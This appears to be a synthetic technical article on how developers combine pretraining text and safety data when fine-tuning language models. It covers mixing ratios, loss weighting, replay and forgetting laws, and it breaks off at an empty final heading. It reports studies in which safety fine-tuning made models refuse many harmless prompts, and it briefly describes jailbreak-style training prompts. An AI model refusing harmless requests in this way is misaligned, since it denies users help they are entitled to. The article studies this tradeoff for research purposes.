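# Mixing and reweighting pretraining data and safety data when fine-tuning language models

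## Pretraining data, safety data and what a combined training run must achieve

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Developers train it in stages, using different data for each. The model first trains on a very large body of general text, called the pretraining corpus, where it learns grammar, facts and some ability to reason. Later stages use much smaller datasets of requests paired with good answers. Some of these examples are safety data, which show how to respond when a request is harmful or risky, or merely appears to be.

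Fine-tuning a model on a small safety dataset alone can damage what it learned from the large pretraining dataset. Developers therefore often train on both, and they have to decide how much each should count. Mixing sets each dataset's share of training. Reweighting changes how much influence a dataset or single example has on the model.

### The stages of training

Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The next-token loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the token that actually came next, averaged over the text. If the text is "The capital of France is Paris" and the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.5, the loss at that position is about 0.69. If the probability was 0.01, the loss is about 4.6. Training changes the model's parameters, the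 adjustable numbers inside the network, in small steps that lower the average loss.

Pretraining applies this loss to the whole corpus. Fine-tuning is any further training on a smaller dataset. In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025) pretrained their largest model on 100 billion tokens and used fine-tuning datasets of 300,000 to 30 million tokens.

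Supervised fine-tuning uses the same next-token loss as pretraining, so a developer can add the two losses together in one run without a new training method. In fine-tuning, each example is a request with an answer worth imitating, and developers commonly compute the loss only on the answer.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually comes next. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) gave the standard account of the sequence in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. Contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and the researchers trained a second network, the reward model, to predict the rankings. Finally, they used PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, to adjust the language model to earn higher scores from the reward model, with a penalty for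 drifting too far from the version fine-tuned on demonstrations.

InstructGPT followed instructions better than GPT-3 but did worse on several public tests of reading comprehension, commonsense completion and translation. Ouyang and colleagues called this an alignment tax, meaning the general capability a model loses when developers train it to behave as they want. Their partial remedy, PPO-ptx, mixed pretraining updates into the reinforcement learning and is an early example of combining the two kinds of data.

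### What safety data looks like

Three invented examples show the range of requests in safety data. In the first, a user asks for a message that looks as if it came from a neighbour's bank, to trick the neighbour into revealing her password. This request is harmful, and the example pairs it with a refusal. Another user asks which household cleaners give off poisonous gas when mixed. This request is borderline because the answer could help someone prevent an accident or cause harm. A suitable response names the combinations to avoid without explaining how to produce or collect the gas. A third user asks how to kill a frozen process on a laptop. This request is harmless despite the word "kill", and the example pairs it with ordinary technical help.

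Published datasets contain the same kinds of material, often disguised. Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, drew on the public WildJailbreak collection. Its harmful prompts wrap a bad request in role-play or a hypothetical story (a "jailbreak"), and some of its benign prompts wrap an innocent request in the same way. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes using a generator to turn each harmful prompt into two prompts on the same topic, a paraphrase that the model should refuse and a benign counterpart that it should answer. Such pairs provide examples close to the boundary between refusing and answering, on both sides.

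People and classifiers do not always agree on which prompts are harmful. For their paper *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o sort prompts into innocuous, dual-use and harmful. They checked 100 of the prompts by hand and agreed with 78% of the labels. A model fine-tuned on a safety dataset therefore learns, in part, how the dataset's makers judged contested cases.

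### Three aims that pull against each other

A combined run should produce a model that rarely complies with harmful requests, rarely refuses harmless ones, and can still do what it could do before.

The usual measure of the first aim is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests that the model complies with. Testers send the model a fixed list of harmful prompts, and a second model, the judge, labels each answer harmful or safe. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, 2026) used 240 prompts from the HarmBench benchmark. If the judge labeled 24 of the 240 answers harmful, the ASR would be 10%.

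Over-refusal is when a model refuses harmless requests, often because they resemble harmful ones. The over-refusal rate is the fraction of harmless test prompts that the model refuses. These prompts are deliberately difficult. XSTest, a common test, has 250 safe prompts that look unsafe and 200 unsafe ones for contrast.

Neither rate means much without the other, because a model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero. Gupta and colleagues' model moved toward this extreme when they fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model that had already received safety training, on difficult harmful prompts paired with safe answers. ASR on WildJailbreak fell from 11.5% to 2.1%, but refusal of benign prompts that looked like jailbreaks rose from 22.4% to 83.8%. Fine-tuning on the same number of ordinary benign prompts raised that refusal rate only to 32.4%, so most of the increase came from the harmful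 prompts rather than from fine-tuning itself. When they alternated the harmful prompts one for one with benign prompts in jailbreak form, refusal came down to 49.0% and ASR went up to 5.1%. The benign prompts therefore reversed much of the rise in refusals, but the model still refused more than twice as often as it had before fine-tuning.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found a similar tradeoff when they mixed safety examples into later training on code, summarization and science questions. On the open model Mistral-7B, ASR ended on average 51.1 percentage points below its starting value, but over-refusal on a hard benchmark ended 53.4 points above its starting value. A variant that also kept the model's output probabilities near their original values left task scores largely unchanged, but over-refusal, which neither ASR nor task scores measure, could still rise by an amount that varied with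 the model and the benchmark.

The judges also make mistakes. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on multiple-choice science questions, and it then answered safety questions with single letters too. Llama Guard 3, an automated judge, labelled many of these meaningless answers unsafe, so a loss of capability was scored as a loss of safety. In the same experiments, the results from a judge of harmfulness and a judge of refusal did not match, which is understandable, since an answer can engage with a dangerous question and still contain nothing dangerous. An ASR is hard to interpret without the name of the judge and some evidence that the model still writes coherent answers.

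### Measuring what the model has kept

Forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities or behaviour, including safe behaviour, during later training. For example, a model can forget how to refuse while it learns mathematics. It can also forget general knowledge while it learns to refuse, and only this kind of forgetting is an alignment tax.

Bethune and colleagues measured forgetting as the rise in next-token loss on held-out pretraining text, which they used as a proxy for general knowledge. This measure takes little compute, is sensitive, and covers everything in the corpus. The alternative is to test the model on benchmarks. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) used pretraining loss for models they had pretrained, and average accuracy on three tests of science and general knowledge for an instruction-tuned Llama model whose pretraining data was not public.

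Benchmark averages can hide forgetting, because a model that loses ten correct answers and gains ten others keeps the same score. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) instead measured forgetting as the share of questions that a model answered correctly before a training stage and wrongly after it. They then subtracted the changes that chance alone would produce. This correction matters most when questions have few answer options. A model that guessed at random on a yes-or-no test both before and after training would appear to forget 25% of the questions.

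During pretraining, loss and benchmark scores can agree closely. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compared models of several sizes and several ways of stretching a limited supply of data, and found that benchmark results fell on a single curve when plotted against validation loss. Some benchmarks were scored by the loss on the correct answer, because small models' accuracy is near chance, but those scored by ordinary accuracy also followed a single curve.

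Fine-tuning weakens the link, partly because it changes the text format the model expects. *FineInstructions* (2026) trains models from the start on questions and answers instead of documents. It does not report perplexity (a restatement of next-token loss) and concedes that standard pretraining would probably score better on it. Its models also give low probability to short answers and to the lettered options of a multiple-choice test, so a benchmark scored on those probabilities could understate what such a model can do.

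A model may also answer wrongly when it still has the relevant knowledge. In a controlled experiment in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), accuracy on an old task fell from nearly 100% to around 10% within 150 steps of training on a new one. The researchers were able to recover nearly all of the lost accuracy, and even at the end of the new training they could bring it back to 96%. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) concludes more generally that accuracy at a single point in training cannot show whether knowledge is lost or only hidden.

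A model with lower pretraining loss can even do worse after fine-tuning than one with higher loss. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares versions of a one-billion-parameter model that differ in weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero. After fine-tuning, the version with the lowest pretraining loss, 2.6088, did noticeably worse on reasoning tasks than versions with losses of 2.6208 and 2.7064. Lower loss still tended to go with better results overall, so pretraining loss remains a rough guide.

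A fine-tuning run that mixes in pretraining text directly optimizes pretraining loss, so a lower loss is largely expected. Benchmark scores provide a more independent check on capability.

### One objective, with different restrictions on the weights

All the ways of combining datasets in supervised training fit one formula. Let the pooled data contain N examples, let ℓ(xᵢ; θ) be the loss of a model with parameters θ on example xᵢ, and give each example a weight wᵢ of zero or more, with the weights adding up to one. Training then minimises

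L(θ) = w₁ℓ(x₁; θ) + w₂ℓ(x₂; θ) + … + w_N ℓ(x_N; θ).

The methods differ in how freely a developer may choose the weights.

| Method | Weight of one example | Numbers to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Concatenation | 1 ÷ N | None |
| Global mixing ratio, two datasets | Share of its dataset ÷ size of its dataset | One |
| Per-domain weighting, D domains | Share of its domain ÷ size of its domain | D − 1 |
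| Per-example reweighting | Any value | N − 1 |

Concatenation pools the datasets and counts each example once per pass. Pooling 99,000 general instruction examples (ordinary requests with helpful answers) with 1,000 safety examples gives each example a weight of 1/100,000. Safety data then makes up 1% of the total only because of its size.

A global mixing ratio instead fixes the safety data's share of the training weight. If the developer sets it at 10%, each of the 1,000 safety examples has a weight of 0.1/1,000 and each of the 99,000 general examples has a weight of 0.9/99,000, so a safety example counts eleven times as much as a general one. Examples within each dataset still have equal weights. Concatenation is the special case in which the chosen share equals the safety data's share of all the examples.

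Per-domain weighting divides the data further, into domains such as code, medical questions, fraud and self-harm, and assigns a share to each. It is the same as a global ratio when there are only two domains, and becomes per-example reweighting when each domain holds a single example, which lets weights vary within a dataset too. Wu (2026) points out in the survey *Data Optimization for LLMs* that data selection is also a form of weighting, since discarding an example gives it a weight of zero.

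Methods that weight each example separately need a criterion other than L for choosing the weights, such as a score for each example or the loss on a separate validation set. Choosing the weights to minimize L would put all the weight on whichever example the model already predicts best.

A developer can weight an example by multiplying its loss or by drawing it more often. Bethune and colleagues drew each example from the pretraining corpus with probability p and otherwise from the fine-tuning set, so the expected loss is (1 − p) times the fine-tuning loss plus p times the pretraining loss. Marek and colleagues wrote the same idea as the new task's loss plus λ times the loss on earlier data. Dividing by 1 + λ shows that earlier data gets λ/(1 + λ) of the total weight, or about 91% for the λ of 10 that they used in one experiment.

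Reported shares can mislead for this reason. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado mixed 500 safety examples with 5,000 task examples, a share of 9.1% by count. Within each batch, the small group of examples used for one training step, their code averaged the loss separately for each kind of data. The plain version then added the two averages with equal weight, so safety data carried half the weight in any batch that contained both kinds. Example length also changes the weight of safety data when the loss is an average over tokens. If refusals are 30 tokens long and ordinary answers are 300, safety data that makes up 10% of the examples provides only about 1% of the answer tokens.

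### How much to replay and how much safety data to include

Two different shares often go under the heading of "the mixing ratio". The replay fraction, p, is the share of a later training stage that comes from an earlier stage's data, here the pretraining corpus unless stated otherwise. Its main purpose is to limit forgetting. The safety fraction, s, is the share of the mixture that is safety data, and it bears on ASR and over-refusal. With task or instruction data making up the remainder, the full objective is

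L = (1 − p − s) × task loss + p × pretraining loss + s × safety loss.

The three shares add up to one, so in a run of fixed length, more of one kind of data means less of another. The pretraining fraction p and the safety fraction s need different tests, because a steady pretraining loss does not show whether the model refuses dangerous requests, and a lower attack success rate (ASR) does not show whether it has kept its general knowledge.

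Most studies vary the amount of pretraining data or the amount of safety data, but not both. Bethune and colleagues tried five pretraining data shares between 0 and 5%, across twelve domains and five model sizes, with no safety data in any run. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) also varies only the replay share, and shortens the earlier stage as that share grows to keep the total number of steps constant. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado replayed no pretraining text and kept the number of safety examples at 500 throughout.

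The word "replay" is also ambiguous because it can refer to any earlier data. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes replay that combines the base model's original post-training data with text the model generated itself. A 10% replay share in that recipe is a different treatment from a 10% share of pretraining text, so results for one do not carry over to the other without a direct comparison.

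## Concatenation: pooling the two datasets at their natural sizes

With concatenation, the sizes of the datasets determine the pretraining fraction p and the safety fraction s, so neither has to be chosen. When one dataset is ten thousand times larger than the other, the smaller one has almost no influence.

Suppose a developer has 500 billion tokens of pretraining text and 50 million tokens of safety data. Safety data makes up 0.01% of the pool, so a training batch of 4 million tokens contains about 400 safety tokens on average. If each safety example is 200 tokens long, that is two examples per batch, and about one batch in seven contains no safety data.

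Suppose the developer instead adds a fine-tuning stage of 1 billion tokens to the pretrained model, with s at 10% and pretraining text making up the rest. This stage uses 100 million safety tokens, or two passes over the safety set, and 900 million pretraining tokens, or 0.18% of the corpus. A given safety token therefore appears about 1,100 times as often as a given pretraining token, whereas under concatenation they appear equally often.

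Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, write the number of passes over the smaller dataset as

r = h × D_total ÷ D_target,

where h is that dataset's share of training, D_total is the length of the run in tokens and D_target is the size of the dataset. In the example, 0.1 × 1 billion ÷ 50 million gives 2. A run of 10 billion tokens at the same 10% share would make 20 passes, and a trial run of 100 million tokens would get through only a fifth of the safety set. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) warns that a small trial and a full run can therefore differ greatly in repetition even when their mixing ratios are identical, so the best ratio in the trial may not be the best in the full run.

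### Three ways to give a small dataset more weight

A developer who wants safety data to count for more than its size can copy the safety examples, draw them more often, or multiply their loss. On average these have the same effect. Each training step follows the gradient, which is the slope of the loss with respect to every parameter. Let g_S be the average gradient over the safety examples and g_G the average over the general ones. The earlier pool of 1,000 safety examples and 99,000 general examples shows how each method reaches a 10% safety share:

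- **Copying.** Eleven copies of each safety example make 11,000 examples in a pool of 110,000. A random draw has an expected gradient of 0.1g_S + 0.9g_G.
- **Sampling.** Drawing from the safety set with probability 0.1, and from the general set otherwise, gives 0.1g_S + 0.9g_G directly.
- **Loss weighting.** Draws from the original pool are safety examples 1% of the time. Multiplying their loss by 10, and the general loss by 0.909, gives 0.01 × 10g_S + 0.99 × 0.909g_G, which is again 0.1g_S + 0.9g_G.

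In *Upsample or Upweight?* (2024), Li, Xu and colleagues proved the general case for sampling and loss weighting. The right loss weight for a dataset is its desired share divided by its natural share. *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* (2021) treats oversampling as copying the data and then training as usual.

The equality holds only for the average, and a real training step uses one batch. With loss weighting, a few safety examples carry very large weights, so the gradient changes a lot depending on which examples happen to be in the batch. Li and colleagues proved that loss weighting never has lower gradient variance than sampling. If α is the desired share of the small dataset and β its natural share, and all examples have gradients of similar size, the average squared gradient of a single draw grows by a factor of

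α²/β + (1 − α)²/(1 − β).

Going from 1% to 10% gives a factor of 1.8. Going from 0.01% to 10%, as in the pretraining example, gives about 101.

Li and colleagues also compared loss weighting with sampling in a model translating English into Czech, with 56 million training pairs, and Romanian, with 600,000. The gradient's size varied more between batches with loss weighting (a variance of 2.25) than with sampling (0.62). The model learned faster with sampling at every setting they tried, although both methods eventually reached the same validation loss. *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients* (An, Ying and Zhu, 2020) reports the same advantage for sampling in regression, classification and a reinforcement learning problem.

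In a short run, loss weighting also leaves most of a small dataset unused. A run of 1 billion tokens drawn from the 500-billion-token pool at natural proportions would include about 100,000 safety tokens, or 0.2% of the safety set, each with its loss multiplied by 1,000. Drawing 10% of the run's tokens from the safety set would instead cover the whole set twice.

### Repetition and memorisation

When a small dataset is sampled more often, the model sees the same examples repeatedly and may memorise them. *FictionalQA* (2025) reviews earlier research and finds consistent evidence that repetition increases the amount of training text people can extract from a model, and that larger models memorise after fewer repeats.

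Sedova and colleagues studied how many times a model can train on a small dataset before overfitting when the rest of the mixture is fresh. In one setting, they combined 50 million tokens of German, the same size as the invented safety set, with effectively unlimited English. Loss on held-out German text first fell, then rose as the model overfitted. When it began to rise depended on the number of passes over the German data, not directly on the German share of the mixture. The best number of passes reached 15 to 20, well above an earlier rule of thumb of about four for runs that repeat all their data. The researchers attribute the difference to the steady supply of new English text.

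They describe the falling value of repeats with a formula. A dataset of size D, seen r times, is worth as much as

D × (1 + r₁(1 − e^(−(r − 1)/r₁)))

tokens of new data, where r₁ is a constant fitted to experiments. If r₁ were 10, two passes would be worth 1.95 passes of new text, but twenty would be worth only 9.5.

The safe number of passes depends on the model and the type of training. Sedova and colleagues' models had at most 805 million parameters, and the larger ones overfitted sooner, though they reached a lower loss before doing so. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that the best number of passes over a fixed dataset approaches one as models grow. Models in the fine-tuning experiments of *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* trained for up to 64 passes before overfitting. None of these experiments used safety data, and all judged overfitting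 by loss. A model that had memorised stock refusals could have a low loss on held-out refusals of the same kind and still refuse harmless requests, so a developer repeating safety data would need to check over-refusal separately.

Training on a larger dataset can work better than repeating a smaller, higher-quality one. When Sedova and colleagues treated the top 1% of web documents by quality as the scarce dataset, loss after 30 billion training tokens was 2.80, compared with 2.33 when they used the top 10%. If the same holds for safety data, a developer may gain more from adding less polished examples than from making more passes over a small, carefully edited set.

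### Counting tokens or examples

"Natural size" can mean the number of examples or the number of tokens, and the choice changes what concatenation does. *Hierarchical Balance Packing* (2025) sets out the two usual ways of averaging the loss over a batch. If example i has a total loss of lossᵢ over Tᵢ tokens, and the batch has B examples, then

token mean = (loss₁ + … + loss_B) ÷ (T₁ + … + T_B)

sample mean = (loss₁/T₁ + … + loss_B/T_B) ÷ B.

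In the earlier example of 30-token refusals among 300-token answers, refusals that make up 10% of the examples have 1.1% of the weight under the token mean and 10% under the sample mean.

*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA's report on its model of that name, describes a fine-tuning process that begins with the token mean and then switches to an average in which every conversation counts equally, so long outputs dominate less. In the example above, that switch would multiply the refusals' weight by about nine without changing the data.

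### Pooling compared with training in sequence

A developer can also train on one dataset after the other. In the invented case, pooling spreads the safety tokens over about 125,000 steps, while training in sequence gives 125,000 steps with no safety data, followed by 12 or 13 steps with only safety data. Each token counts once in both runs, but the pooled run includes pretraining text at every step, which counteracts changes that would damage general ability, and the final steps of the sequential run lack that protection.

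*Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* compared several schedules and measured forgetting as loss on general web text. Replaying old data and introducing the new data earlier both reduced forgetting significantly.

Li and colleagues compared schedules for training a language model on English, Italian, Chinese and Swahili. Their corpus had 2,733 billion English tokens and 1 billion Swahili tokens, so Swahili's natural share was about 0.03%. The oversampling setting in the table raised it to about 9%, an increase similar in size to the one in the invented safety example.

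| Schedule in Li and colleagues | English loss | Swahili loss |
|---|---|---|
| Natural sizes throughout | 2.67 | 4.09 |
| Smaller languages added only near the end | 2.77 | 3.26 |
| Smaller languages oversampled throughout | 2.91 | 3.12 |
| Oversampled at first, then natural sizes | 2.75 | 2.94 |

Concatenation gave the best English results and by far the worst Swahili results. Even adding the smaller languages late, with extra weight, worked much better for Swahili than including them throughout at their natural size, so the extra weight mattered more than being present from the start. Oversampling early gave the best Swahili result, which is the reverse of the usual practice of teaching safety last. Applying that order to safety data would be risky, because these models were learning a language from scratch, and lower loss on Swahili is weak evidence of whether a model taught early to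 refuse dangerous requests would still refuse them after further training.

### A theoretical bound for mixing two sources

Learning theory offers a more general account of when natural sizes are the right choice. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, considered a classifier that sorts inputs into two classes and has to do well on one target distribution. It has m training examples, a share β from the target and the rest from another source. The learner gives the target examples a total weight of α and picks the classifier with the lowest weighted training error. With high probability,

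target error ≤ best possible target error + C√(α²/β + (1 − α)²/(1 − β)) + 2(1 − α)A.

The term with C is the sampling error, which comes from having a limited number of examples. C is

4√((2d log(2(m + 1)) + 2 log(8/δ)) ÷ m),

where δ is the allowed probability that the bound fails and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexibly the available classifiers can label data. The square root that multiplies C is smallest, at exactly 1, when α equals β. In other words, sampling error is lowest under concatenation. The expression inside the root is the same one that gives the extra gradient noise from loss weighting. Raising a dataset's share from 0.01% to 10% makes it about 101, so the sampling error is about ten times larger, as if the pool had a hundredth as many examples.

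The last term is the penalty for mismatch between the sources, and it grows with the weight on the other source. A combines a measure of how much the two sources differ with the lowest total error a single classifier can achieve on both. If the sources match perfectly, A is zero and concatenation is optimal. Otherwise the target should get more weight than its natural share.

Ben-David and colleagues illustrate this with d = 1,601 and A = 0.715. For a pool of 1,000 target examples and 99,000 others, their formula gives a best target weight of about 7.8%, compared with the natural 1%. With more than about 3,130 target examples, the best target weight is 100%, because giving any weight to the other data makes the bound worse, however much of that data there is.

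They tested the idea on Amazon reviews, training classifiers to tell positive from negative reviews, with clothing as the target. The weight that minimised an approximate version of the bound also gave low test error. However, the bound's values were not realistic. For book and DVD reviews, the mismatch alone was above 0.5, the error rate of random guessing.

The premises fit language models poorly because a model must handle both general tasks and dangerous requests, which gives the developer at least two targets. If the target is safety alone, minimising the bound means dropping the pretraining text once there is enough safety data, which would risk the forgetting that mixing is supposed to prevent. If the target is general ability, it can mean dropping the safety data. A developer could define the target as a blend, for example 90% ordinary requests and 10% harmful or borderline ones.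 In the version of the bound for several sources, the measured difference between training data and target disappears when the weights match that blend. But the developer still has to choose the blend, and the frequency of dangerous requests is a poor guide to how much the answers matter.

The bound also assumes that the learner finds the classifier with the lowest weighted error, regardless of where training starts. But fine-tuning starts from a pretrained model and often stops early, and the order of the data affects the result.

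The numbers are uninformative for large networks, because the VC dimension of a neural network generally grows at least as fast as its number of parameters. If d is one billion and m is 100,000, C is about 2,000, but an error rate cannot exceed 1. Even if each of 500 billion pretraining tokens counted as an independent example, C would be about 1.3. The bound shows why extra weight on a small dataset has a drawback, but a developer cannot use it to choose a ratio.

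### Safety-Tuned LLaMAs

Concatenation works better when the general dataset is also small. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 general instructions from Alpaca, a public dataset, so safety data made up 0.5% to 9.1% of the examples. To make the safety data, they took questions that people had written to provoke harmful answers, had GPT-3.5 turn them into instructions and write safe responses, and reviewed the responses by hand. Most of the responses were refusals.

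The researchers trained LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B for four passes over the pooled data. They used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. Without safety data, LLaMA 7B gave unsafe answers to 44 of the first 50 malicious instructions the researchers checked. Harmfulness scores from an automated judge began to fall with only 100 safety examples and fell substantially with 500 to 1,000.

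Adding 2,000 safety examples hardly changed LLaMA 7B's general ability. Its score went from 77.16 to 77.09 on BoolQ, a reading test, and from 79.65 to 79.33 on PIQA, a test of physical common sense. These tests cover a narrow range of skills, and leaving the original parameters unchanged may have limited forgetting.

The main drawback was over-refusal. The model trained with 2,000 safety examples responded with excessive caution to more than half of 50 safe prompts from an early version of XSTest. Bianchi and colleagues suspected that the training data had too few harmless requests that resembled harmful ones.

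The phrasing of the safety data also mattered. Models whose safety data was phrased as questions, such as how to break into a house, complied with harmful instructions more often than models whose safety data was phrased as instructions. The tests did not include jailbreaks, so they don't measure how the models handle deliberate attempts to get around their training.

The general data stayed at 20,000 examples in every run, so the number of safety examples and their share rose together. The results cannot show whether 500 safety examples would have been enough among 200,000 general ones, where their share would have been 0.25%. Separating the two effects would require varying the number and the share independently.

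### Holding the ratio at 50/50

A recent recipe instead fixes the ratio during midtraining, a late stage of pretraining that adds selected data. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model on about 300 million tokens of synthetic documents about AI behaviour and 300 million tokens of replayed pretraining data.

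The synthetic datasets differed in size, so the sampling software repeated each one as often as needed to fill its half of the training mix. Datasets on a single type of unsafe behaviour had 80 to 90 million tokens each, and the model was trained on each about 3.3 to 3.7 times. A combination of three such datasets had about 262 million tokens and needed little repetition. The replayed text came from a 128-million-token collection on formal logic, which was repeated about 2.3 times.

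Pooling the same files at their natural sizes would have made synthetic documents about 39% of training for the smallest single-topic dataset and 67% for the combined one. Any difference between the resulting models could then have come from the share of synthetic data as well as its content. The 50/50 ratio keeps the share equal, but the model sees the smaller datasets about three times as often as the combined one. When the run length is fixed, datasets of different sizes cannot have both the same share and the same number of passes.

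## How much pretraining data to replay during fine-tuning

O'Brien and colleagues used replayed text for half of their run, but a developer who only wants to limit forgetting may need far less. Bethune and colleagues state in their abstract that replaying 1% is enough to stop a model from forgetting its pretraining data. Their figures support only the weaker claim that 1% removes most of the forgetting that replay can affect.

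They pretrained five models, with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters, on RedPajama V2, a public collection of web text. They then trained each model further on twelve domains from The Pile, another public collection, including arXiv papers, computer code, mathematics exercises, Wikipedia and Enron emails. To imitate scarce data, they kept only 300,000 to 30 million tokens of each domain. They did 1,500 runs in all across the different settings.

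Each run lasted 12,000 steps, long enough for the models to overfit. Loss on held-out text from the new domain fell and then rose, and the researchers measured the models at its lowest point. Pretraining loss rose throughout fine-tuning, so a developer who trains past that point should expect more forgetting than the researchers report.

### The forgetting law

Bethune and colleagues fitted the same formula to the results in each domain:

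L_after = L_before + A × D^β ÷ ((1 + Bp)N)^α + E.

- L_before and L_after are the pretraining loss before and after fine-tuning.
- D is the number of distinct tokens in the fine-tuning set, so further passes over the same text do not increase it.
- N is the number of parameters in the model.
- p is the replay fraction, written as a proportion, so 1% is 0.01.
- A, B, α, β and E are positive constants, estimated separately for each domain.

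The middle term grows with D because a model with more fine-tuning data takes more steps to reach its lowest loss on the new domain and drifts further from its starting point. The term shrinks as N grows, and replay multiplies N in the formula. For arXiv papers B is 544, so 1% replay reduces this term as much as making the model 6.44 times larger. The researchers interpret this as some of the parameters still being used for the pretraining text, B times more efficiently. They did not look for such a division inside the networks, and the formula could fit just as well if this explanation were wrong.

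E is 0.05 or 0.06 in every domain. One might expect zero, because a very large model fine-tuned on almost no data should forget almost nothing. Bethune and colleagues attribute E to the learning rate, which controls how far the parameters move at each step. During pretraining, the learning rate fell to a hundredth of its peak, and those small final steps lowered the loss. Fine-tuning used a constant rate of one thirtieth of the peak, about three times the final pretraining rate. These larger steps undo part of the earlier improvement, and would do so even if the model trained only on pretraining text. More replay therefore cannot remove E, although a different learning-rate schedule might. The researchers kept the rate constant because a falling schedule requires knowing the run's length in advance.

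The formula predicts the pretraining loss with an average error of about 0.5%. When fitted only to models of up to 334 million parameters and datasets of up to 3 million tokens, it predicted the results for larger models and datasets with an average error of 0.83%. Fitting it to small runs could save a lot of computing. The 334-million-parameter model took less than half an hour on four processors to reach its lowest loss on 3 million tokens, while the largest model took up to seven hours on eight processors with 30 million tokens.

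### Does 1% replay prevent forgetting?

For arXiv papers, A is 1,523, α is 0.74, β is 0.30 and E is 0.06. With 30 million fine-tuning tokens and no replay, the middle term for the smallest model is

1,523 × 30,000,000^0.30 ÷ 41,000,000^0.74 ≈ 1,523 × 175 ÷ 430,000 ≈ 0.62.

Replay of 1% multiplies the denominator by 6.44^0.74, or about 4, which leaves 0.16. The table gives the same calculation for the other replay fractions and for the largest model.

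| Replay fraction | Rise in loss before E, 41 million parameters | Rise in loss before E, 1.27 billion parameters | Reduction from replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 0.049 | None |
| 0.1% | 0.45 | 0.035 | 27% |
| 0.5% | 0.23 | 0.018 | 62% |
| 1% | 0.16 | 0.012 | 75% |
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.004 | 92% |

With 1% replay, a quarter of this forgetting remains, plus E, which replay does not reduce. Including E, the smallest model's pretraining loss rises by 0.68 without replay and 0.22 with it. The typical probability that the model gives to the correct next token therefore falls by about half without replay and by about a fifth with it. The largest model's loss rises by 0.109 without replay and 0.072 with it. Replay reduces this rise by only a third because E is larger than all the forgetting that replay can reduce.

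"Prevents" is therefore too strong. The same paper's conclusion says that 1% "helps mitigate" forgetting, which fits the numbers better. Bethune and colleagues also compared forgetting with the progress models had made in pretraining, and found that small models fine-tuned on arXiv papers could lose up to 80% of that progress, apparently with 1% replay in the mixture.

The benefit of replay also depends on the domain. With the smallest model and 30 million tokens, the fitted constants for mathematics exercises give a rise of 1.76 without replay and 0.06 with 1% replay, again excluding E. For Wikipedia, 1% replay reduces the rise from 0.12 to 0.06. Mathematics exercises look much less like ordinary web text than Wikipedia does, so fine-tuning on them causes more forgetting for replay to correct.

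The formula is less informative about small effects because its errors are percentages of the whole pretraining loss. If that loss were 3, an error of 0.48% would be about 0.014, slightly more than the rise of 0.012 calculated for the largest model with 1% replay.

### Larger models

Many models in use are far larger than the ones in these experiments. If the arXiv formula held for a model with 8 billion parameters, 30 million fine-tuning tokens would raise the loss by only about 0.013 before adding E, even without replay. Similarly, Harmon and colleagues found minimal forgetting in models with 7 to 32 billion parameters after a few passes over small sets of reasoning examples, with slightly less in the larger models.

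Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, report much worse damage. The general ability of instruction-following Qwen models could collapse even after fine-tuning on small datasets for relatively few steps. The fine-tuning used low-rank adaptation, with fewer than 0.5% as many trainable parameters as the original model. These added parameters combine to change every weight in the original network, although developers often assume that the method limits forgetting.

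Riemer and colleagues used narrow tasks, such as writing headlines or rewriting text in simpler words, whereas Harmon and colleagues studied models trained on worked reasoning problems. A small fine-tuning set does not guarantee that a large model will avoid forgetting, so a developer would need to measure how much it forgets.

### Repeating a small replay set

In their main experiments, Bethune and colleagues replayed each passage of pretraining text at most once. To test whether a small stored sample would be enough, they then fine-tuned the smallest model on arXiv papers with 1% replay, limiting the available pretraining text to between 32,000 and 3.2 million tokens.

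A small sample of pretraining data was enough when the fine-tuning set was also small, because the run reached its lowest loss quickly and used little replay data. With more fine-tuning data, the run lasted longer and repeated the sample many times. The model then began to overfit the replayed text, and its loss on other pretraining text rose.

Replaying 1% pretraining data requires little text. In one run at this rate, the model reached its lowest loss on the new domain after about 1,800 steps. Each step used 32 passages of 1,024 tokens, so the model had trained on about 600,000 tokens of replayed text. By then, it would have gone through a 32,000-token sample about 18 times, but would not have finished a 920,000-token sample. Even the largest model, with its bigger batches, would use only about 14 million replayed tokens in a full run of 12,000 steps. A developer can easily store that much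 text, and the more varied it is, the less the model can overfit it.

### How replay affects the new task

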